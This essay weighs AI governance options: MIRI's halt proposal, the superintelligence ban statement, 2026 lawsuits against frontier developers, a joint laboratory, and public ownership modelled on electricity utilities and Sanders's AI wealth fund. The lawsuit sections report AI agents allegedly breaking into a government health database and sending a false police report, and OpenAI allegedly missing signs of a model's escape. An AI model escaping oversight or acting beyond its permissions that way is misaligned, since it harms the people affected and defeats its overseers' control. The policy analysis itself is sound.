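Supporters of a halt reply that safety researchers would have more time to study existing models without new ones replacing them every few months. This would help, but MIRI also expects the hardest safety problems to appear only in much more capable systems. Decades of work on today's models might therefore never provide the evidence needed to end the halt.

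Some companies would rather use AI to do the safety research. MIRI calls this an irresponsible gamble because it means trusting early systems that may be unable to solve the problem or may not work toward a solution. MIRI's opponents can argue that a halt without such systems might never produce a solution.

Companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI published a technical paper with GPT-2 in 2019, but in March 2024 Fortune described its decision to publish "less and less" of its research as it became more commercial. This secrecy slows competitors and makes outside criticism harder, just as official secrecy would, but it doesn't slow the company that has the secret. A government that banned only publication would therefore create many of the drawbacks of a research ban while the leading companies carried on as before.

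### The superintelligence statement

Far more people have supported a ban in principle than have endorsed any detailed treaty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that the work would be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among the supporters.

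The statement is short, and people with very different politics can sign it because it leaves out the difficult parts of a ban. It sets no compute limit and does not mention inspectors, chips or research, so someone could sign it and still oppose most of MIRI's treaty.

The statement's two conditions put the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence. That is reasonable for something irreversible, but the statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how many dissenters would be too many. The condition about the public is a useful addition because, under MIRI's treaty, the American and Chinese governments could lift the limits without asking anyone else, and world leaders would decide what evidence was enough.

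### The lawsuit of November 2026

Four American non-profits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) are asking a court to order a similar halt. On 12 November 2026 they filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack on Hugging Face and lists later incidents, in which AI agents allegedly entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

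The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including developing superintelligence or human-level general AI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The groups also use warnings of catastrophe from the companies' own executives as evidence.

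California nonprofits want a judge to bar the companies they are suing from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The second request addresses the danger that MIRI's treaty handles least well. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

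The plaintiffs face serious legal obstacles. A practice is normally "unlawful" under this statute only if it breaks some other law, and private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property because of it. The companies can also point out that California wrote a law specifically for frontier models, SB 53, which requires disclosure but does not forbid training. A judge may hesitate to impose a stricter rule than the legislature did, particularly one that requires deciding which systems count as "more capable".

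The state's own case is narrower. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the same statute, but only against OpenAI. It accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment, and of missing signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. A court could order OpenAI to test its models more safely without deciding whether anyone may build superintelligence. That makes the state's case easier to win, but winning it would not end the race between companies.

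A victory for the non-profits would bind only the companies they sued. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Those six months could still be valuable if governments used them to negotiate, but the injunction would not make them do so.

The companies also cannot easily arrange a pause among themselves. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that some of their chief executives support slowing down. But when Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google publicly agreed to "pace the frontier", AI users in Florida and California sued, accusing them of illegally restraining competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Some of the same companies are also being sued for refusing to stop. Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by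 allowing competitors to cooperate on safety under public supervision.

### A joint international laboratory

Some people would let the most advanced work continue, but only in a joint laboratory set up by governments, which would have the exclusive right to train models above an agreed limit. With no rivals to beat, the laboratory could delay a model for as long as its safety tests required. Member countries would share the results, so none would have to fear that another was about to gain a decisive lead.

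Guerreschi's coalition for a new Baruch Plan supports international control of this kind, while Signore Galilei prefers partial controls as more feasible.

MIRI objects that an international laboratory would not know how to make superintelligence safe either. Removing competition gives researchers more time but does not solve the technical problem, and political leaders might still press the researchers for results. MIRI would consider a globally monitored project only as a possible way to resume development after a long halt and much more progress on safety.

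The laboratory would also concentrate power. It might be better for many governments to control the most capable AI than for one company to, but countries outside the project would have even less choice than they have now. Members would have to agree on who could use the models, and for what. A government that later left the project could bring home scientists who had learned the most advanced methods there.

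The joint laboratory's exclusive right would have to be enforced against everyone else, which would require most of the chip registers, inspections and research limits in MIRI's treaty. The laboratory's members would also have to agree on how to run it.

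## Public ownership: from electricity to AI companies

A government can also try to control AI by owning the companies that make it. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed that the American public own a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies, and President Trump showed interest in much smaller stakes. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation. Electricity is a useful precedent because governments tried many combinations of private companies, regulation and state ownership during the twentieth century.

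### Why electricity became a utility

In the 1880s and 1890s many American cities let competing electric companies run separate wires along the same streets. This was expensive, because most of the cost of a network is the same whether it serves half the homes in a town or all of them. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two.

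Suppose a town has 100,000 homes. A network of wires costs $30 million a year no matter how many homes use it, and generating the power costs another $400 a year per home.

| Invented figures | One network | Two networks, each serving half the homes |
|---|---|---|
| Wires | $30 million | $60 million |
| Power | $40 million | $40 million |
| Total cost | $70 million | $100 million |
| Cost per home | $700 | $1,000 |

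Competition is also unlikely to last. If one company gets 80,000 of the homes, its cost falls to $775 per home, while its rival's rises to $1,900. The larger company can undercut the smaller one until the smaller one fails or is bought. The survivor can then charge well over $700, because a new competitor would first have to pay for a second network.

Some cities built or bought their own electric systems. Elsewhere, governments gave one private company the exclusive right to serve an area. In return, the company had to supply everyone there at prices a public commission approved. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's leading electric company, publicly asked for this kind of regulation in 1898, since it would protect him from competitors and a city takeover. New York and Wisconsin set up state commissions in 1907.

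State regulation could not control holding companies, which owned utilities in many states and often charged them inflated fees. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the private industry, and Insull's collapsed that year. State regulation also had not gotten private companies to serve most of the countryside, where a mile of wire might reach only a few customers. In the mid-1930s about 90% of urban American homes had electricity, compared with about 11% of farms.

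### The Tennessee Valley Authority and the farm cooperatives

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods and sell cheap power in parts of seven southern states. It first charged households 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours each month and less after that, while the national average was about 5.5 cents. President Roosevelt wanted these prices as a "yardstick" for judging private power companies, and several neighbouring companies cut their own rates. The companies called the comparison unfair because the TVA paid no federal income tax and could assign part of the cost of its dams to flood control.

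The dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) forced more than 15,000 families off their land. In the 1960s and 1970s the TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors, but it cancelled eight of them after spending billions of dollars, and its customers had to cover the cost. In 1985 it shut down all its working reactors over safety problems. Public ownership brought cheap power to a poor region, but it did not guarantee good management.

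The Rural Electrification Administration, founded in 1935, lent money at low interest to build power lines but owned none itself. Most of the loans went to cooperatives that farmers set up and owned. Simpler designs cut the cost of a mile of line from as much as $2,000 to under $1,000. Nearly 80% of farms had electricity by 1950, and almost all did a few years later. Rising farm incomes would have paid for some of these connections anyway, but private companies had shown little interest in most of them. Some companies responded to the cooperatives by building "spite lines" to the most profitable farms in a district, which left the cooperative with customers too scattered to cover its costs.

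### State ownership in France and Britain

In 1946 France merged about 1,450 electricity and gas companies into state enterprises, chiefly Électricité de France (EDF), and compensated the owners with bonds. Most French towns and villages already had electricity, so nationalisation increased investment more than it expanded access. To end the post-war shortages, EDF built large dams, one of which flooded the village of Tignes in 1952 despite residents' protests.

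After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government decided to get most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. EDF ordered reactors in batches, using a few standard designs initially based on an American licence. It connected 58 reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8% in 1974 to about 75% in 1990, and households have usually paid less than the European average. American utilities, which were mostly private and ordered many different designs, cancelled more than 100 reactors over roughly the same period.

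France adopted this programme without a vote in parliament. EDF's later record is much worse. It began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007, expecting to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor started supplying power in December 2024 and cost about €13 billion. In 2022 EDF had to shut down several reactors, mostly newer designs, because of corrosion, while the government was making it sell power cheaply to hold down bills. EDF lost €17.9 billion that year. The state, which had sold a minority of the shares in 2005, then bought them back.

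Britain nationalised its electricity supply in 1948, taking over more than 500 suppliers, most of which already belonged to local councils. A public body had built the national grid before the Second World War. Roughly a third of farms had mains electricity in 1948, and most of the rest got it over the next two decades. But Britain's nuclear programme went badly. The government chose a new British design and let different contractors build different versions of it. The first of these stations, Dungeness B, was due in 1970 but produced no power until 1983. When the government privatised the industry around 1990, it had to keep the nuclear stations because investors did not want them.

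Britain and France both had state ownership, so ownership alone cannot explain why France did better. France was building many copies of a reactor that already worked. A state-owned AI company could probably build data centres in the same way, but developing a frontier model is more like Britain's task of making a new design work.

### Money, control, service and a public alternative

People who cite electricity as a model for AI may want a public share of the profits, public control over decisions, a duty on companies to serve everyone on fair terms, or a public option (a publicly run service alongside private ones). A country can have any one of these without the others.

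| Aim | An example without the other three |
|---|---|
| Share of profits | Alaska pays its residents from a fund built on oil revenue, while private companies produce the oil |
| Control of decisions | The US government's "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto some decisions but pays no dividend |
| Duty to serve | A private American utility must supply everyone in its area, but its shareholders keep the profits |
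| Public option | Swiss public institutions publish their own AI model, Apertus, and hold no stake in private developers |

These aims can also conflict. When the French government made EDF sell cheap power in 2022, customers paid less but the company's finances worsened. An AI company whose profits paid for public benefits would face pressure to keep its prices high.

### Sanders's 50% tax

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would create a state-owned investment fund and give it half of every large American AI company. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50%. The company would pay no cash, and its existing shareholders would keep all their shares, which would then make up the other half of the company.

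| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held by private owners | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Shares held by the fund | 0 | 1 billion |
| Value of one share | $1,000 | $500 |
| Value of the private owners' shares | $1 trillion | $500 billion |
| Value of the fund's shares | $0 | $500 billion |

The table assumes that the company's total value stays the same, though it would probably fall if investors expected the government to manage the company badly.

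The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing or selling models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The Treasury would adjust this threshold every year. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), the tax would cover companies such as Nvidia, Dell and Tesla as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

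Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. At that rate, the fund's share of the $1 trillion company would contribute $25 billion a year, or about $74 for each American. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the whole fund could pay everyone more than $1,000. Reason's headline is wrong about the timing, because the payment would be yearly.

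It is unclear where the cash would come from. The fund would receive half of any dividends, so the company in the example would have to pay out $50 billion a year for the fund to receive $25 billion. The leading AI developers have mostly been losing money, and Semafor quotes a prediction that they will pay no normal dividends "for a very long time". Without dividends, the fund would have to pay much less or sell shares, which the bill does not require and which would reduce the public's half. Payments from even Alaska's established fund fell from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

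### The cost of new investment

*The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, objects that the tax would take money these companies need for research. This misreads the bill, which uses receipts only to decide which companies must hand over shares.

A stronger version of this objection concerns new investment. Whenever the company sold new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. If investors put in another $50 billion, the $1 trillion company would be worth $1.05 trillion, and the fund's half would grow by $25 billion. Private owners as a group would have spent $50 billion to gain $25 billion, so they would invest only if they expected the money to at least double in value. That would be a serious problem for an industry that depends on raising huge sums, including money for safety work.

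The French state took control of EDF but also helped it borrow and invest. Sanders's fund would put no money into the companies, and the bill forbids using its assets to rescue a failing company. His office says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses. That is true of the original stake, but Congress could still come under pressure to protect payments voters had come to expect. R Street points out that the government rescued certain financial companies it sponsored after explicitly declining to guarantee their debts.

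### How the fund would vote

The fund would get half of each class of shares, so a founder could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes. With half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority, but it would need the support of at least one private shareholder to pass anything. In his article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promises equal representation on each company's board.

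A seven-person commission would cast the votes and choose the fund's directors. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this reduced profits. They could learn about a company's powerful unreleased models and try to stop it from releasing a dangerous one. *Reason* argues that a company that acts against its own financial interests will ruin the fund. That is too strong, because solvency is one of the goals and preventing a disaster can save a company money. Still, the bill gives no guidance on how much profit to give up for each of the other goals.

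Under the bill, the Senate majority leader draws up four of the seven lists of candidates for commissioner, and the Speaker of the House draws up the other three. Sanders's office calls these lists from Congress "bipartisan," but if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all seven, though no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. The president could dismiss commissioners only for misconduct or poor performance, but the Supreme Court may no longer allow that kind of protection.

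Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. This would be extremely difficult for a company like Google, which uses AI in most of its products. No company with other businesses could own part of an AI company either. Read literally, this would force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that taking half of a company's stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders calls the measure a tax, and Congress has broad power to tax. But a court could easily see a demand for half of a company's ownership and votes as a seizure rather than a tax. The question may not reach a court soon, since Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

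### Whether the public has a claim to half

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He concludes that the public should share in the wealth, as Norwegians and Alaskans do with oil wealth.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that those funds hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). The difference matters because an AI model, unlike Norway's oil, has to be invented, which depends partly on engineers, chips and investors' money.

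Sanders's argument supports some payment for the use of people's work, but it does not justify a share of 50%, or making a company that builds robots pay as much as one that trained a chatbot on millions of books. The people whose work was used live all over the world, but the fund would pay only people in the United States.

### Trump's smaller stakes

The Trump administration had already taken stakes in more than two dozen companies when it turned to AI companies. One of the largest deals was with the chip maker Intel, which gave up about 10% of its shares when officials converted an earlier grant into an investment. Trump told reporters in June that stakes in AI companies could become "a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%.

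OpenAI then suggested giving the government 5% of the company, the Financial Times reported on 2 July. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites a value of about $42.6 billion for that stake. If the government paid out 5% of that value each year, as Sanders's fund would, each American would get about $6 a year. According to Tom's Hardware, the plan would have included other developers such as Google, Meta and Anthropic, but none had indicated that it would take part.

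Officials also had not agreed on what to do with the shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the money into Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children.

A stake this small would affect the government's judgement more than its finances. OpenAI's offer became public while the company was waiting for official approval to release GPT-5.6 widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a shareholding would give the government an interest in decisions about limiting OpenAI's models. Officials might approve a risky model to protect the share price, or delay one from a competitor in which the government owned no shares. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

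In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders argue that companies offer shares because they expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up. They would rather tax the energy that AI companies use and have governments build their own AI. A tax still gives the government some interest in the industry's growth, but not in the success of one company over another.

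### The case for full nationalisation

Some writers on the left think Sanders asks for too little. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly complain about partial nationalisation. Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks a few very rich people should not control it while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it.

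He also says the owners should get nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he explains that readers mistook his column for a call to rescue the companies, partly because France paid so much for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. He thinks the government should use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Ackerman's earlier article, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, describes the difficulties of nationalising AI companies. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse the next year. Ackerman concedes that outright nationalisation may be impossible under the Act, but thinks the government could come close by demanding very low contract prices. He expects courts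 to defer to national security claims and would consider adding judges to the Supreme Court if they did not.

This is a dangerous way to pursue his goal. Ackerman wants to protect democracy from a few powerful people, and he objects to the industry's growing ties with the security services. But the law he would use gives emergency powers to the president and directs production towards defence. The first president to use it on the AI companies might share none of his aims. He has a much stronger argument that private owners should not decide alone about a technology this dangerous, but licensing, inspections or a power to block releases could also address that concern.

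In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders later proposed a more limited form of nationalisation, in which the government would take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. The government could then pay a fair price without spending an enormous sum, which would avoid much of the constitutional problem. But it would also take on the companies' losses and have to pay to keep training competitive models.

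### State control of information

David Sacks, who attacked Sanders's plan (Ma, 2026), and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI companies, both worry about state control of information. Electricity offers little guidance on this danger, because the TVA could not change what its customers read. But people ask chatbots about elections, wars and medicine, and an owner can influence the answers through training.

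Under Sanders's bill, the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and its five goals do not include promoting a political view. But "public safety" is vague, and officials could use it to justify suppressing answers they consider harmful. They could also apply pressure in private, without a vote.

Sanders's supporters can reply that a handful of executives already have this power and that voters cannot remove them, which is a good reason to want some public oversight. However, people who distrust one company's model can now compare its answers with a competitor's. If the same commission held half the votes in every large American developer, the competing models would no longer be fully independent. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, but American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* doubts that anyone could enforce this rule,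 since the fund's directors would pursue the same goals at every company.

### Innovation and public equity

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which technologies will succeed, so many companies have to try different ideas. He thinks both "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as government shareholdings would lead officials to favour particular firms and technical approaches. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

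The history of electricity partly supports Thierer. State ownership worked well when engineers knew what to build and needed money to build a lot of it, but Britain's reactors show how expensive an official's choice of technology can be. His argument is weaker against a small stake without votes, which would not let the government choose any technology. It also leaves open how much innovation is worth when a new model might be dangerous. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so he might consider a slower pace a success, but it would make the $7 trillion fund he estimates much less likely.

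Wilkins and Tucker defend government shareholdings in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They think the argument about socialism distracts from whether the public will have any say in how a few companies change work and public debate. Many countries in Europe and Asia own parts of major companies, including Volkswagen and Renault. The US government's Intel shares rose to about five times what it paid for them. But Wilkins and Tucker criticise the Trump administration for making such deals with almost no public discussion.

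The Intel profit is weak evidence, because a rising share price does not show that the government improved the company. Volkswagen is a mixed example. The state of Lower Saxony, which holds a fifth of the votes, has helped to protect German jobs, but its representatives did not prevent the company from cheating on emissions tests for years. Public shareholders can influence the decisions they hear about, but managers may hide others from them. Wilkins and Tucker are right that democratic control requires public debate, but a government could hold that debate about AI rules without owning any shares.

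### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Training a model resembles building an electricity network, because the cost is the same however many people use the result. Running the model costs more with each additional user, so the comparison is stronger when training costs are high relative to running costs. If 100 million people use AI and running it costs $100 a year for each of them, the total running cost is $10 billion a year.

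| Yearly training cost for each developer (invented figures) | Cost per user with one developer | Cost per user with two developers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $110 | $120 |
| $20 billion | $300 | $500 |

In the first row, competition adds only 9% to the cost, and users would probably get that back through better products and lower prices. The second row looks much more like the electricity industry, and future training runs may move the AI industry in that direction.

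So far the AI industry has not behaved like a natural monopoly. Several American companies sell frontier models, open-weight models are only months behind, and prices have fallen steeply. A second power line to a house adds almost nothing, but a second model may be good at different things, and many businesses use both. Open-weight models weaken the comparison with electricity further, because a new supplier can offer one without paying for any of the training.

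A monopoly could still develop. If one company's unreleased models greatly sped up its own research, competitors might fall too far behind to recover. Advanced chips and large data centres are also much harder to duplicate than software. Governments should therefore watch for a growing lead, but they cannot justify taking over AI companies now by arguing that only one can survive.

### Utility rules and public models

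A government could regulate AI companies as utilities without owning them. Full utility regulation would include price limits, usually based on a company's costs plus a fair return on its investment. Such limits would suit AI badly because a regulator would struggle to set prices that fall so quickly, and a guaranteed return on investment would give companies a reason to build more data centres than they need.

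The duty to serve is more useful. It could require a company whose model others depend on to publish its terms, treat similar customers alike, and give reasons when it refuses someone. This would have helped the hospitals and banks that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing. The company would not necessarily have to give everyone every model. An electric company can refuse to connect a building with dangerous wiring, and a regulator could likewise let an AI company require security checks, as long as every applicant faced the same ones.

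A public model gives people an alternative to private companies' models without regulating those companies. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released one, Apertus, in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its training data covers more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, so outsiders can study the model more thoroughly than most open-weight models. By a common rule of thumb, training took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

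Apertus was well behind the best private models when it came out. It can still serve schools, researchers and public offices that value independence and transparency more than top performance. The TVA also influenced private companies by showing what power could cost, and a good public model could do the same for AI services. But a weaker model will not be much help to a bank that needs to find flaws before attackers do, and a public model as capable as the best private ones would raise the same question of whether to publish its weights.

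| | Share of profits | Control of private companies | Duty to serve | Public option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half | Half the votes | No | No |
| Stakes of 1% to 5% | Small | Little formal control | No | No |
| Full nationalisation | All | Complete | Only if the state adopts one | No |
| Utility rules | No | Limited to prices and service | Yes | No |
| Apertus | No | None | No | Yes |

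### Who would get access

Sanders's bill would not require any company to serve more people, charge less or publish its weights. The commission could push for wider access as part of "fair competition" or restrict a model for "public safety". The fund would lose value if a company gave away a model it could sell, so the public's shareholding would be a reason to keep weights private.

Full state ownership would make it easier to widen access at home, because a government could pay for services that lose money, as it did to bring electricity to farms. It would also make it easier to restrict access, since officials who wanted to reserve the best model for the armed forces would no longer have to persuade a company or defend an export order in court.

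People in other countries would have no vote over a nationalised American company. A British bank or a Kenyan hospital could lose its access whenever the US government's priorities changed, as users abroad lost Fable 5 in June. A public model with open weights, such as Apertus, would protect them from this.
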